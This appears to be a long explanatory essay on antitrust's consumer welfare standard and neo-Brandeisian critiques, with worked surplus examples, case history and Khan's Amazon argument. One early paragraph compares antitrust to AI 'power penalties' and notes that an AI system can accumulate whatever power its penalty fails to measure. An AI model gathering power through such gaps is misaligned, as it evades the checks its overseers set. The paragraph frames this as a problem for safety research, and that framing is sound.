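# The consumer welfare standard and broader conceptions of harmful corporate power

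## What antitrust law measures, and why the choice is disputed

Antitrust law limits what companies may do to weaken competition. In the United States it rests mainly on three statutes that Congress passed in 1890 and 1914, and it covers price-fixing between rivals, mergers, and the ways a firm comes to dominate a market. Hardly anyone defends price-fixing, but people have long disagreed about what makes a company's power harmful, and therefore about what courts should measure.

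Suppose an online store sells household goods for less than anyone else, year after year. Small manufacturers come to depend on it for most of their sales. Its warehouses become the largest employer in several counties, and legislators from those counties consider the warehouses before voting on anything that matters to the company. The consumer welfare standard is the rule that antitrust law should condemn conduct only when it harms buyers, chiefly through price, output, quality or innovation. Shoppers have no complaint, so under this standard the company has so far done nothing wrong. The neo-Brandeisians, scholars and officials who want antitrust to disperse private power as well as protect buyers, would also count the effects on the manufacturers, workers and legislators. Lina Khan, who later chaired the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), made an argument of this kind about Amazon.

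Researchers who want to stop an AI system from gathering power face the same choice when they write a power penalty, a term in the system's objective that lowers its score when it gains power. The penalty has to measure something specific, such as the resources the system holds or what people would lose if it stopped serving them, and the system can accumulate whatever the penalty leaves out without lowering its score.

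### What Congress prohibited

Section 1 of the U.S. Sherman Act of 1890 outlaws every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade or commerce among the several States". Section 2 makes it a felony to monopolize, or try to monopolize, any part of that trade. Penalties now reach $100 million for a corporation and ten years in prison for a person. In 1914 Congress added the Clayton Act, which forbids mergers whose effect "may be substantially to lessen competition", and the FTC Act, which gave a new commission authority over "unfair methods of competition".

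None of these phrases comes with a measure of harm. Congress did not define "monopolize" or "restraint of trade", and courts cannot apply section 1 literally because, as a Cato Institute article points out, virtually every commercial contract restrains somebody's trade. A farmer who promises her whole crop to one mill, for example, can no longer sell it to another. Courts therefore read the ban as covering only unreasonable restraints, but they must then decide which restraints are unreasonable. In *Leegin* (2007), the Supreme Court described the Sherman Act as "a common-law statute", meaning that judges work out its rules case by case as economic conditions change. Some officials resist this approach, including Mark Meador, a Republican commissioner at the FTC, who has argued that the Clayton Act is more specific and that judges should stick to its text. But a judge who does so still has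 to decide what counts as less competition and what purpose competition should serve.

The best-known judicial answer to that last question comes from a case about railway land, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Northern Pacific Railway Company v. United States* (1958). Congress had granted the railway's predecessor about forty million acres in the Northwest. When the railway sold or leased the land, it often required the buyer or tenant to ship whatever the land produced on the railway's lines, as long as its rates matched those of competing carriers. Justice Hugo Black, writing for the Court, said that the Sherman Act rests on the premise that free competition will yield "the lowest prices", the best use of resources, high quality and material progress, while also favoring "the preservation of our democratic political and social institutions".

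Both sides can quote that sentence. Hovenkamp (2026), in *Antitrust's Goals for Production*, reads it as restating three complaints about monopoly that the Court had listed in the 1911 *Standard Oil* case, namely high prices, limited production and poor quality. A neo-Brandeisian can point to its mention of democratic institutions. Black did not rank the economic benefits against the democratic ones. He wrote that even if someone doubted the premise, the policy of the Act was competition. He assumed that the benefits would arrive together, so he left judges no guidance about a store whose prices fall while its power over other people grows.

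The ruling is harder to reconcile with a strict price test than the famous sentence is. The railway's clause bound a shipper only when the railway matched its competitors' rates, so on its face nobody paid more for freight by obeying it. The Court still struck it down because the railway had used its power over land to exclude other carriers and had taken away its buyers' freedom to choose among them. For tying arrangements of this kind, the Court did not require an inquiry into the precise harm. A defender of the consumer welfare standard can reply that a rival gains little by cutting its rates if the railway can match the cut and keep the traffic, so rates may stay higher for everyone. That seems plausible, but Black's rule did not require the government to prove it.

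### One market in numbers

Economists have exact terms for the harm that a price test is meant to detect, and a hypothetical market can illustrate them. In this market, the highest price at which all Q units of a product will sell is P = 100 − Q. The keenest buyer would pay almost 100, and each further buyer would pay a little less. Each unit costs 40 to make.

When many firms compete, one that charges 41 loses its customers to one that charges 40. The price settles at 40, which just covers the firms' costs, and buyers take 60 units. Consumer surplus is the difference between the most buyers would have paid and what they do pay, added over all purchases. On a graph it is a triangle 60 units wide and 60 high (from 100 down to 40), so its area is ½ × 60 × 60 = 1,800.

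If one firm now takes over the whole market, it has market power, which is a seller's ability to keep its price above the competitive level without losing so many sales that doing so becomes unprofitable. The firm limits its output because selling an extra unit means lowering the price of every unit. At 30 units it charges 70 and takes in 2,100. A thirty-first unit would lower the price to 69 and raise revenue to 2,139. That gain of 39 is less than the 40 the unit costs to make, so the firm stops at 30.

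| | Competition | Monopoly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Units sold | 60 | 30 |
| Price | 40 | 70 |
| Consumer surplus | 1,800 | 450 |
| Profit | 0 | 900 |
| Total welfare | 1,800 | 1,350 |

Buyers are worse off by 1,350. Of this, 900 goes to the firm as a profit of 30 on each of the 30 units it sells. The remaining 450, which economists call deadweight loss, goes to no one. It is the value, above cost, of another 30 units that people would have bought at 40 but that the firm now chooses not to make.

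The last row of the table is total welfare, meaning consumer surplus plus producers' profit, whoever receives it. Someone who cares only about total welfare objects to the missing 450 but is indifferent to the 900. An article in ProMarket explains the reasoning, which is that a dollar to a producer is as good as a dollar to a consumer. Suppose the takeover also cut the cost of a unit from 40 to 30. The firm would sell 35 units at 65 and make a profit of 1,225, leaving buyers a surplus of 612.50. Total welfare would be 1,837.50, slightly more than under competition, although buyers would have lost about two thirds of their surplus. The takeover would therefore pass a total welfare test but fail a consumer surplus test. The label "consumer welfare" does not settle which test is right, because Robert Bork, the law professor who did much to popularize it, used it for a version of total welfare.

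Monopsony is market power on the buying side, such as an employer's power to hold wages down. In a variation on the earlier example, firms in many towns compete to sell the same product at 40, but in one town a single firm does all the hiring. Each worker makes one unit, wages are the only cost, and to attract L workers the firm must pay each of them 10 + L. Several employers bidding against each other would drive the wage up to 40 and hire 30 people. The lone employer hires 15 and pays them 25 each, because hiring a sixteenth would raise everyone's wage to 26, adding 41 to the payroll and only 40 to sales. The town has half as many jobs as it would under competition, and they pay 15 less. Consumer surplus is still 1,800, because firms elsewhere make up the missing units at 40.

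Hovenkamp argues that buyers and workers mostly want the same thing from antitrust, since a more competitive market produces more and needs more people to do it. The table supports his argument, since a monopolist that makes 30 units where competing firms made 60 needs about half the labor. His argument applies less well to workers in the one-employer town, where the product market is already competitive. Many lawyers would include those workers by reading "consumers" broadly. According to the Cato Institute article, antitrust lawyers usually use the word to mean a defendant's trading partners, including laborers and suppliers. That reading covers the underpaid workers but not the legislators in the warehouse counties, who never traded with the company.

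### Brandeis and private power

All these sums come out the same whether the monopolist spends its 900 on dividends or on lobbying. Louis Brandeis, a Boston lawyer who advised Woodrow Wilson on business regulation and then sat on the Supreme Court from 1916 to 1939, would have thought that a serious omission. Large corporations troubled him mainly because of the power they gave some people over others.

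Brandeis put the case most fully in 1915, in testimony to a federal commission on industrial relations that Strum (1995) reprints in *Brandeis on Democracy*. He said that American men could vote without fear but had no effective voice at work. In his view, a very large corporation could outlast any strike, so even strong unions could not deal with it as equals. He granted that most of its managers acted in good faith. He wanted workers to have better food and housing, but added that "we may have all those things and have a nation of slaves". He thought concentrated power was dangerous in a democracy even when its holders used it well, and compared it to a truck too big for the public highway, which a community may ban even if the driver is careful.

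In *Other People's Money and How the Bankers Use It* (1913), Brandeis called the Astor fortune regrettable and even undemocratic, but no danger to political or industrial liberty. He considered investment bankers dangerous because they controlled far more money than they owned. One chapter, *A Curse of Bigness*, describes how the Burlington railroad, which Boston merchants had built and run, passed to allies of the banker J. P. Morgan. Brandeis wrote that in nearly every such absorption, some community or group of people lost its financial independence. He wanted whoever proposed a combination to bear the burden of proof.

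Brandeis was also willing to see shoppers pay more. In *Competition That Kills* (Harper's Weekly, 1913), he discussed a shop that sold the well-known dollar watch for sixty-seven cents, and argued that the watch's maker should be free to forbid the discount by contract. He warned that price-cutters would otherwise ruin the regular dealers, and called the displacement of independent businesses by huge corporations "a grave danger to our democracy".

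For the most part, Brandeis did not think that protecting democracy meant giving up low prices or efficiency. In the same article he predicted that the shopper's gain would be brief and that monopoly would follow, and he generally believed that giant firms were inefficient, partly because no director could know enough about so many businesses. The truck comparison is the exception, since it would apply to an efficient and well-meaning giant too. It also raises the problem of how to measure whether a corporation is too large, as a highway department can do by weighing a truck, and Brandeis did not solve it. He came closest in the testimony that Strum reprints, where he said that if a union is powerless to win a share in running a business, that is some proof that the business is too large.

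### The two camps

The consumer welfare camp formed in reaction to the courts of the mid-twentieth century, which sometimes weighed low prices against the survival of small local shops. Scholars associated with the University of Chicago complained that a judge with two goals could justify either verdict. They wanted judges to ask only whether the conduct hurts consumers. The Supreme Court began to adopt this test in the late 1970s, and by 1979 it was calling the Sherman Act a "consumer welfare prescription". The Cato Institute article, which defends this tradition, also warns about the power of officials, because an enforcer who may act for workers, small firms or democracy can always find some group to act for. Its example is a recent merger of two advertising agencies, which the FTC approved on condition that the new company not steer advertising according to publishers' political views.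 Brandeis might have shared this concern. Khan, quoted in The American Prospect, calls him "extraordinarily consistent" in distrusting concentrated power in both business and government.

The neo-Brandeisians took up his name in the mid-2010s and came to office in 2021, with Khan at the FTC, Jonathan Kanter at the Justice Department's Antitrust Division and Tim Wu in the White House. *Neo-Brandeis Goes to Washington* (Crane, 2025) sums up their aims as breaking the consumer welfare standard, protecting interests such as labor and small business, and subjecting corporate power to much more scrutiny, especially in technology. In 2023 the two agencies issued merger guidelines that for the first time made protecting workers from monopsony a central aim of merger law. Crane finds few other results. The agencies challenged 49 mergers in 2022, the busiest of the three fiscal years for which he had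 figures, but fewer than the 55 challenged in 2001 under George W. Bush. A court blocked the FTC's ban on clauses that stop employees from joining a competitor. He also thinks it is decades too early for a verdict, because the Chicago scholars taught and published for decades before judges accepted their views.

Some of the neo-Brandeisians' ideas survived the change of government in 2025. Gail Slater, who took over the Antitrust Division under Donald Trump, told conservatives to fear "Tyranny.com" as they fear "Tyranny.gov", while still professing some version of the consumer welfare standard. The courts have changed their approach less. According to the Cato Institute, most of the cases the Biden agencies won depended on traditional consumer welfare analysis.

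## What the consumer welfare standard means and the case for it

Defenders of the consumer welfare standard support different versions of it, and at least three are in use. The Supreme Court has used the phrase since 1979 without settling whose welfare it covers. All of the versions prohibit a cartel that only raises prices, but they can lead to different results for a merger that both raises prices and cuts costs.

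### Three versions of the standard

Robert Bork developed his version in articles in the 1960s and in his book *The Antitrust Paradox* (1978). He argued that consumer welfare was the only legitimate goal of antitrust law, but he counted producers' profits as part of it. He called consumer welfare "merely another term for the wealth of the nation" (quoted in Hovenkamp, *Is Antitrust's Consumer Welfare Principle Imperiled?*). This is in substance total welfare, which does not change when a dollar moves from a shopper to a shareholder. The usage lasted until at least 2005, when Charles Rule, who had led antitrust enforcement at the Justice Department under Ronald Reagan, told a federal commission that consumer welfare and total welfare were "just two different labels for the same concept" (Orbach, 2010, *The Antitrust Consumer Welfare Paradox*).

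Economists normally use "consumer welfare" to mean the welfare of buyers alone. By that definition, conduct is harmful if it lowers consumer surplus, however much profit it creates. Orbach lists several scholars who want antitrust to work this way, including Robert Lande and Steven Salop.

In Hovenkamp's version of the standard, antitrust should encourage markets to produce as much as sustainable competition allows, with correspondingly low prices. He counts quality and innovation as kinds of output. The word "sustainable" presumably excludes output that firms could maintain only by selling at a loss. He uses "consumer" as a term of art for anyone who loses when a firm restricts output, including suppliers and workers who face a monopsonist.

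### Williamson's trade-off

In 1968 the economist Oliver Williamson published a diagram of a merger that both creates market power and lowers costs. Such a merger could occur in the competitive market from the previous section, where demand is P = 100 − Q, a unit costs 40 to make, and buyers take 60 units at a price of 40. The firms merge into one, which cuts the cost of a unit to 30 and raises the price to 50. (The firm could earn more at 65, but a higher price might attract new competitors.) Buyers now take 50 units. Their surplus falls from 1,800 to ½ × 50 × 50 = 1,250, while the firm makes a profit of 20 on each of 50 units, or 1,000. Total welfare rises by 450, from 1,800 to 2,250.

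Williamson's diagram divides this change into three areas. Buyers pay 10 more for each of the 50 units they still buy, which transfers 500 from them to the firm. Williamson treated this transfer as neither a gain nor a loss. Buyers also give up ten units that were worth between 40 and 50 to them and cost 40 to make, a deadweight loss of ½ × 10 × 10 = 50. The firm saves 10 on each of the 50 units it still makes, a gain of 500. The net gain is 500 − 50 = 450.

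A judge who followed Bork would approve this merger, but one who looked at consumer surplus or output would block it. Those last two tests agree when demand stays fixed and everyone pays the same price, because consumer surplus and output then always rise and fall together. They can give different answers when a seller can charge different people different prices. Suppose the merged firm knew the most that each buyer would pay and charged exactly that. It would sell to everyone willing to pay at least its cost of 30, for a total of 70 units, but buyers would have no surplus.

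| | Competition | Merger, one price of 50 | Merger, each buyer pays the maximum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Units sold | 60 | 50 | 70 |
| Consumer surplus | 1,800 | 1,250 | 0 |
| Profit | 0 | 1,000 | 2,450 |
| Total welfare | 1,800 | 2,250 | 2,450 |

In the last column, output is higher than under competition, and buyers no longer gain anything from the market. Hovenkamp's formula pairs high output with low prices, so he need not approve of this outcome. But the formula does not settle what a court should do when output and prices both rise.

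Williamson thought that fairly small savings would usually justify a merger. On a typical assumption about how buyers respond to price, he calculated that a 4 percent cut in costs makes up for a 20 percent rise in price. In the example, an even smaller cut would have been enough. If the merger had lowered unit cost only from 40 to 39, the firm would have saved 50 in all, enough to cover the deadweight loss from raising the price by a quarter.

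Hovenkamp objects that these figures depend on perfect competition before the merger, which is rare in the mergers that agencies challenge. If the price had already been 60, with costs at 40, and the merger raised it by the same 10, sales would fall from 40 units to 30. The ten lost units were worth between 60 and 70 each to buyers and cost 40 to make, so the loss is 250 rather than 50. To offset it over the remaining 30 units, the firm's costs would have to fall by more than 8 a unit rather than 1. He adds that a merger may make it easier for the remaining firms to raise their prices together, in which case buyers across the whole market pay more and only the merged firm saves anything. Most savings from mergers also come from producing on a larger scale. If they are large enough to raise output, prices fall and both tests give the same result.

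Bork's version is also hard to use. A judge would have to estimate the size of the savings, the number of units they apply to and the shape of the demand curve. Hovenkamp knows of no American court that has based a judgment on such a calculation. Bork himself called measuring efficiencies in a particular case "utterly insoluble" and instead assumed that they exist. Under a consumer test, a judge has to decide only whether the price will rise or fall, though this can still be difficult when the firms claim that savings will cancel out any increase.

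### From *Brown Shoe* to *Reiter*

Bork was reacting against decisions such as *Brown Shoe Co. v. United States* (1962). Brown, a shoe manufacturer that also ran shops, had bought Kinney, a chain of family shoe stores. Together they made less than 5 percent of the country's shoes, although their share of retail sales was much larger in some cities. The Supreme Court held the merger unlawful. Chief Justice Earl Warren wrote that the law protects competition, not competitors, but he added that Congress had wanted to preserve small, locally owned businesses and had accepted that "occasional higher costs and prices" might result. The Court also worried that the merged company's shops could undersell independent ones. Hovenkamp, who disagrees with Bork about much else, calls it "assuredly wrong" to condemn a merger because it saves money.

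Four years later, in *United States v. Von's Grocery Co.* (1966), the Court ruled against a merger between the third and sixth largest grocery chains in Los Angeles, which together had 7.5 percent of the area's grocery sales. Justice Hugo Black's opinion focused on how the number of owners with a single store had fallen from 5,365 in 1950 to 3,818 in 1961. He did not find that grocery prices had risen or would rise. Justice Potter Stewart complained in dissent that the only consistent thing about the Court's merger cases was that "the Government always wins".

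Bork's phrase entered the law through *Reiter v. Sonotone* (1979). Kathleen Reiter had bought a hearing aid, and she sued five manufacturers on behalf of buyers like herself, alleging that they had fixed prices. The Clayton Act lets anyone injured in "business or property" sue for three times the damages. The manufacturers argued that a person who overpays for something she uses herself has suffered no such injury. The Supreme Court disagreed because money is property. In its opinion, it cited Bork's book, published the year before, for the idea that Congress had designed the Sherman Act as a "consumer welfare prescription".

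The Court did not have to decide in *Reiter* whether consumer welfare includes profits. It would be odd to read the case as adopting Bork's definition, because the Court let buyers sue for money that they said had gone to producers, and Bork's definition does not count such a transfer as a loss. In 1984, when the Court struck down limits on televised college football, it repeated the phrase and called restrictions on price and output the "paradigmatic examples" of what the Act prohibits. Orbach complains that judges do not analyze the standard, and that scholars on opposite sides pick whichever judicial remarks suit them.

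### What Congress intended

Defenders of the consumer welfare standard argue that Congress intended it, that judges need a single aim they can apply, that price and output are measurable and track people's welfare, and that other laws can deal with other harms.

Bork made the historical argument in a 1966 article on the debates that preceded the Sherman Act of 1890. He had some good evidence. Senator John Sherman's early drafts outlawed arrangements that tended to "advance the cost to the consumer", and Sherman told the Senate he would leave companies like Standard Oil alone if they did not try to raise prices. Bork also relied on an exchange in which Senator George Edmunds, who chaired the Judiciary Committee, said the Act would not apply to a Kentucky cattle dealer who won all the trade through superior skill. Such a dealer would take business from small rivals just as a ruthless one would,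 so Bork concluded that the senators must have been thinking of consumers, who benefit from the dealer's efficiency.

But the wording about consumers never became law, as *Original Intent and the Sherman Antitrust Act* (Grandy, 1993) points out. In March 1890 Senator Orville Platt said he was "entirely sick of this idea that the lower the prices are the better", and the Senate sent Sherman's bill to the Judiciary Committee. The committee rewrote it in less than a week, removing the reference to consumers' costs and a provision that would have let consumers sue over price increases. It also dropped an amendment by Senator Nelson Aldrich that exempted combinations whose purpose was to lower the cost of production. Aldrich's amendment came close to Bork's own view of efficiency, and Sherman had opposed it, saying it "practically fritters away the substantial elements of this bill".

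Grandy also reads the cattle dealer example differently. Edmunds explained that the man had only competed with his adversaries, not bought them off. Senator George Hoar added that monopoly meant using means that keep others from competing fairly. In Grandy's reading, the senators cared about how the dealer had treated his rivals, regardless of the effect on cattle prices.

The dates also make a technical meaning unlikely. Glick (2018), in *The Unsound Theory Behind the Consumer (and Total) Welfare Goal in Antitrust*, notes that Alfred Marshall's textbook, which introduced consumer surplus to English-speaking readers, came out in 1890, after the debates had ended. However, a senator could object to high prices without knowing about consumer surplus.

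Grandy's evidence seems to refute Bork's claim that Congress put consumers first. It is weaker support for the view that Congress put producers first, because that view relies partly on the words "full and free competition", which the committee also struck out. Lande, whom Grandy discusses, thinks Congress wanted to stop producers from taking consumers' money. If he is right, Congress would have objected to the 500 transferred in the merger example, and its intentions would favor consumer surplus over Bork's version of the standard.

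Defenders can give up the historical claim and say instead that Congress left judges to develop the law. Newman, in *Lawless Antitrust*, objects to treating the statutes as a "blank check" for judges. He argues that Congress passed the Clayton Act in 1914 to reject a judge-made rule. *Brown Shoe* and *Von's Grocery* arose under that act's merger section, which Congress had strengthened in 1950, so the debates of 1890 could not have settled them. Judges who were free to choose consumer welfare in 1979 are also presumably free to replace it now.

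### One aim for judges

Bork wrote that antitrust policy could not be rational until lawyers had decided what the law was for. *Brown Shoe* is his best evidence, because if judges may protect small shops as well as low prices, a company that wants to obey the law cannot know whether cutting its prices will count for or against it. Dorsey, Manne and colleagues, in *Consumer Welfare & the Rule of Law*, defend the modern standard as objective, consistent and reliable. Some of its critics also accept that judges need a criterion. Bush, Glick and Lozada want to abandon the standard, but they say that telling courts to protect competition is not enough, because a court would still have to decide which kinds of competition are legitimate.

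The main objection is that judges can agree on the aim and still disagree about nearly every case. Hovenkamp concedes that no welfare test removes the need for policy judgment. He thinks Bork's definition of welfare mattered less than Bork's beliefs about business practices. Bork thought nearly every practice except open price-fixing saved money or did no harm, and that a merger was harmless unless it left a single firm in the market. He demanded strict proof that a practice did harm but none that it saved money. A judge who shares those beliefs will usually find for the defendant under any of the three versions.

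Hovenkamp suspects that this leniency helps explain why antitrust has failed to keep prices close to costs. He cites a working paper that estimated the average markup, the percentage by which price exceeds the cost of making another unit, at about 18 percent in 1980 and 67 percent in 2017. He is cautious about the cause, because the spread of technologies with high fixed costs would also raise markups. Still, the rise is some evidence that choosing the right aim for antitrust was not enough.

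A defender can reply that people who agree on an aim can at least use evidence to correct each other. Something like this happened with Bork's assumption about savings. The agencies' 2010 merger guidelines required merging firms to prove that their savings depended on the merger and were large enough to prevent a price increase. It is harder to see what evidence would settle how much extra shoppers should pay to keep a shoe shop locally owned. Hovenkamp says that nobody has calculated what a world of smaller firms and higher prices would cost, and that people's purchases suggest they do not want one.

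His point about purchases is weaker than it seems. One shopper cannot keep a local shop open by paying more there, so she may sensibly go to the chain even if she would vote for a rule that saved the shop. But the neo-Brandeisians should still estimate the cost, because a judge who had to weigh their aims against prices would need that estimate.

### Whether price and output track welfare

Price and output are proxies, measurable quantities that stand in for how well off people are. Welfare economists have been finding problems with such proxies for most of a century. In Glick's view, Bork ignored what they had learned.

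One problem is that surplus adds up people's gains and losses in dollars. Suppose a rich patient would pay $1,000 for a drug that eases his mild headaches, while a poor patient with worse headaches can pay only $100. The drug does more for the poor patient, but at a price of $50 his surplus is $950 and hers is $50. A policy that raised his surplus by $60 and took away her $50 would count as an improvement. Adding these figures makes sense only if a dollar is worth the same to everyone, and Bush and colleagues say the method therefore gives more weight to what the rich want.

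Economists tried to get around the problem by asking whether the winners from a change gain enough to compensate the losers and still be better off, even if they never pay. In 1941 Tibor Scitovsky showed that a move from A to B can pass this test and then, once society has reached B, the move back to A can pass it too. This can happen because what people would pay for something depends partly on their wealth, and the change itself makes some people richer and others poorer. Antitrust economists often cite a 1976 paper by Robert Willig as proof that such inconsistencies are too small to matter, but Bush and colleagues say that his own results allow for gaps as large as 97 percent.

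These objections apply most strongly to the total welfare standard, because it requires weighing some people's gains against others' losses. A judge applying a consumer welfare test can usually avoid such comparisons, since if the price of one product rises and nothing else changes, none of its buyers is better off. But the judge would have to compare consumers if an airline merger would raise some fares and lower others. Hovenkamp explains that in such cases the government may avoid the problem by requiring the companies to sell part of the business where prices would rise.

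Glick answers that when a court stops a monopolist, buyers gain and the monopolist loses, so the court cannot show that welfare has risen without comparing the gain with the loss. That seems right. The consumer welfare standard is better understood as a decision to favor buyers than as a finding that society is better off. Many of its defenders could probably accept that, but they would lose some of the scientific authority that the word "welfare" gives them.

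Salop would keep the economic measure. According to Bush and colleagues, he is also willing to count goals such as democracy, but wants judges to treat them as separate from economic welfare and balance them against it. They reply that there is only one kind of welfare, and that it includes democracy if democracy makes people's lives better. Their reply is persuasive as philosophy, but Salop's division may be more useful in court because a judge can at least estimate a change in price.

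Newman (2022), in *The Output-Welfare Fallacy*, raises a different objection, accepting consumer welfare as the goal for the sake of argument but denying that output measures it. His simplest case is misinformed buyers. Suppose the price is 50 and buyers in the example market overvalue each unit by 20, so they behave as if demand were P = 120 − Q. They buy 70 units, more than the 60 they would buy if they were correctly informed and paid the competitive price of 40. The 70 units are worth 4,550 to them and they pay 3,500, so their true surplus is 1,050 instead of 1,800, even though output is higher.

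Newman finds something similar in *FTC v. Indiana Federation of Dentists* (1986). Insurers in Indiana would pay only for the cheapest adequate treatment, and they asked to see patients' x-rays to check. A group of dentists agreed not to send them. The FTC thought this propped up demand for dental work at the expense of insurers and patients, and a unanimous Supreme Court ruled against the dentists. Newman argues that if output were the only test, the dentists should have won.

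His other main example is credit cards that pay rewards. American Express's contracts stopped shops from steering customers toward cheaper cards. Suppose a rewards card costs a shop 3% of each sale and gives the customer 1% back. The shop cannot charge card users more, so it raises all its prices by about 3%. Customers who pay cash bear the whole increase, while those who use the card get 1% back, so everyone has a reason to use it. If they all do, they each pay about 2% more than if the cards had never existed, yet the card company's output has grown.

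In *Ohio v. American Express* (2018), five of the nine justices upheld the contracts. Newman says the majority acknowledged that prices had risen but ruled against the government because card transactions had grown and the government had not shown a fall in output. He also cites a brief from an Australian retailers' association, which said that retail prices fell after Australia banned such contract terms, although retailers had an obvious interest in that conclusion.

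Hovenkamp grants that output and welfare sometimes move in opposite directions. He thinks courts should ignore such cases because they are idiosyncratic and hard to assess, and he says they have never determined the outcome of an American antitrust decision. The dentists' case is compatible with that claim. Customers wanted x-rays sent to their insurers and the dentists agreed not to send them, so a court could condemn the agreement as a loss of quality without deciding how it had affected the amount of dental work.

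*American Express* is harder for him. The majority also said the government had not proved that card transactions cost more than they would in a competitive market, so a defender can blame a lack of evidence. But if Newman is right about the harm, growing output helped the company win a case it should have lost. Neither of them counts how often this happens, which matters more than whether it can happen. Output is probably a decent proxy for an ordinary product whose buyers know what they are getting and bear the full cost. It is much less reliable when somebody else pays, as with insurance and credit cards, or when buyers cannot judge what they need.

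### Harms that other laws might handle

Defenders of the standard can accept that powerful companies cause harms other than high prices. Many of them say that Congress should address inequality through taxes, working conditions through labor law, and political influence through campaign finance law. Hovenkamp writes that questions about the distribution of wealth are important but "lie far outside the boundaries of antitrust law". The economist Carl Shapiro, whom Glick quotes, doubts that antitrust can do much about the political power of large corporations.

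The argument is easiest to follow when the concern is money. In the merger example, buyers lose 550 and the firm gains 1,000. If Congress taxed the firm 550 and gave the money to the buyers, they would be as well off as before and the firm would still be 450 ahead. A court that blocked the merger would prevent that gain. Taxes also reach people whose wealth has nothing to do with market power, which antitrust law cannot do.

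But Congress does not pass a tax of this kind after each merger. Bush and colleagues add that nobody designs taxes to compensate the particular people who lose from a policy, and that those who gain from lenient antitrust can use their gains to influence tax law. They quote the welfare economists John Chipman and James Moore, who wrote in 1978 that recommending a policy because it would be good in combination with some other change "is to wash one's hands of the responsibility for one's own actions".

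A defender can answer that judges would be even worse at redistributing income. A court hearing a merger case examines one market and cannot tell whether the shareholders who gain are richer than the customers who lose, since some shareholders will be pension funds and some customers will be banks. This is a fair reason not to ask judges to redistribute income case by case, but it is a weaker answer to Bush and colleagues, who would also let Congress's goals, such as democracy and the survival of small businesses, shape the standard judges apply.

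The argument also fits Bork's version of the standard better than the others. If taxes can handle distribution, a court has no reason to object when buyers lose 500 to a merged firm, and it should approve any merger that raises total welfare. Someone who prefers consumer surplus is already using antitrust law to decide who gets the money, and needs another reason to protect buyers while leaving everyone else to Congress. Hovenkamp's reason is that a consumer test is far easier to apply. But this practical reason would no longer hold if someone found a workable way to measure one of the other harms.

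Political influence is different because a company can use it to weaken the remedy. A company with a great deal of influence can lobby against stricter campaign finance laws and for approval of its next merger, and legislators whose districts depend on it for jobs may listen. Overcharging customers, by contrast, does not make price-fixing harder to prosecute.

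## Harms to buyers, sellers and workers that price can miss

Khan (2016), then a law student, made the best-known recent attack on price tests in *Amazon's Antitrust Paradox*. She argued that Amazon had become dominant largely by charging shoppers less, and that courts which take low prices as proof of healthy competition would notice the danger too late. Defenders of the consumer welfare standard cannot easily dismiss this argument, because if she is right about the timing, price tests fail buyers too.

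### Amazon's years of losses

Khan starts with Amazon's preference for growth over profit. The company lost money for its first seven years, and in the five years before she wrote, its best annual profit was less than 1 percent of sales. Its founder, Jeff Bezos, had warned shareholders in his first letter that he would put growth first because he thought the business needed a very large scale to succeed. Investors accepted this, and the share price often rose after the company announced a loss. In late 2015 it stood at more than 900 times earnings. A firm whose investors accept losses can keep selling below cost long after a rival has run out of money.

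Khan argues that Amazon sold below cost in ways that kept customers from leaving. Prime membership offered unlimited two-day delivery for $79 a year, but a 2011 estimate put the cost of serving each member at $90 or more. Analysts estimated that customers bought about 150 percent more from Amazon after joining Prime, though some may have joined because they already planned to buy more. When Amazon raised the fee to $99 in 2014, 95 percent of members in one survey said they would definitely or probably renew. They may have felt tied to Amazon or simply liked the service.

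Switching sellers was harder for e-book buyers, because Amazon's files worked only on certain devices. Amazon sold bestsellers for $9.99, even when it paid publishers as much as $14.99, and through 2009 it sold about 90 percent of all e-books. The Justice Department investigated these prices and found that the e-book business as a whole was profitable. It treated the bestsellers as loss leaders, which are goods sold below cost to attract customers who will buy other things. Khan thinks this overlooks how e-books tie readers to one seller, whereas someone who buys cheap socks at Walmart on Monday can easily shop elsewhere on Thursday. But Amazon's share fell to around 65 percent after Apple entered the market, so readers were not completely locked in.

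Her best example is Amazon's purchase of Quidsi, the company behind Diapers.com. After Quidsi turned down an offer from Amazon in 2009, Amazon cut its prices for baby products by up to 30 percent, and its software responded to every price change Quidsi made. Quidsi's managers calculated that Amazon was on course to lose $100 million on diapers in three months. As Quidsi's growth slowed, its investors became reluctant to put in more money, and the company sold itself to Amazon even though Walmart had bid more. The FTC reviewed the purchase and allowed it. Amazon later reduced its main diaper discount from 30 percent to 20 and cut the free Prime membership that came with it from a year to three months.

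Robert Bork had argued that this strategy could hardly ever work. If a business is easy to enter, as shoe shops are, new rivals will appear as soon as the predator raises its prices. If it is hard to enter, as railways are, the victim will be hard to drive out because its tracks have no other use. Khan replies that an online shop is as hard to start as a railway, since attracting customers takes a great deal of money, but almost as easy to drive out as a shoe shop. That seems a good answer to Bork, but her evidence that parents lost money is thinner. Parents still got a 20 percent discount, and Amazon still had large competitors in 2016, when it made 43 percent of online sales of baby supplies, against 23 percent for Walmart and 18 percent for Target. Khan does not show that diapers ended up costing more than they would have if Quidsi had survived.

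The argument also depends on Amazon's presence in many businesses. By some estimates, delivery companies charged Amazon 70 percent less than their regular rates. They made up the difference by charging small shops more, and many of those shops then found it cheaper to pay Amazon to store and ship their goods. Amazon could then earn money from its competitors' sales and use those sales to learn which products were popular. A court that examined each business separately would be unlikely to connect low diaper prices with the higher delivery rates that small shops paid.

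### Recovering the losses

The modern test for predatory pricing comes from *Brooke Group Ltd. v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corp.* (1993), a U.S. Supreme Court case about generic cigarettes. In 1980 Liggett, one of six large American cigarette makers, began selling generics at a list price about 30 percent below that of branded cigarettes. By 1984 generics had 4 percent of the market, and Brown & Williamson started selling its own. Liggett sued, claiming that Brown & Williamson was selling generics at a loss to force their price up and protect the profits on its brands. A jury agreed, but the trial judge overturned the verdict. The Supreme Court also sided with Brown & Williamson, whose lawyer was Robert Bork.

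Since that decision, a plaintiff has had to show that the defendant priced below cost and was likely to recoup its losses. Recoupment means keeping prices above the competitive level long enough to earn back those losses with interest.

Suppose a product costs $10 to make and sells for $10 under competition. A firm charges $8 for two years and sells 1 million units a year, losing $4 million in all. Its rival leaves the market, and the firm raises the price to $11. If it still sells 1 million units a year, it earns an extra $1 million annually and needs four years without new entry to break even. With interest at 10 percent a year, the firm is $4.2 million behind when it raises the price and does not break even until the sixth year of higher prices. If a newcomer forces the price back to $10 after only two years, the firm has recovered half its losses, ignoring interest, while buyers have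 saved $4 million and paid back $2 million.

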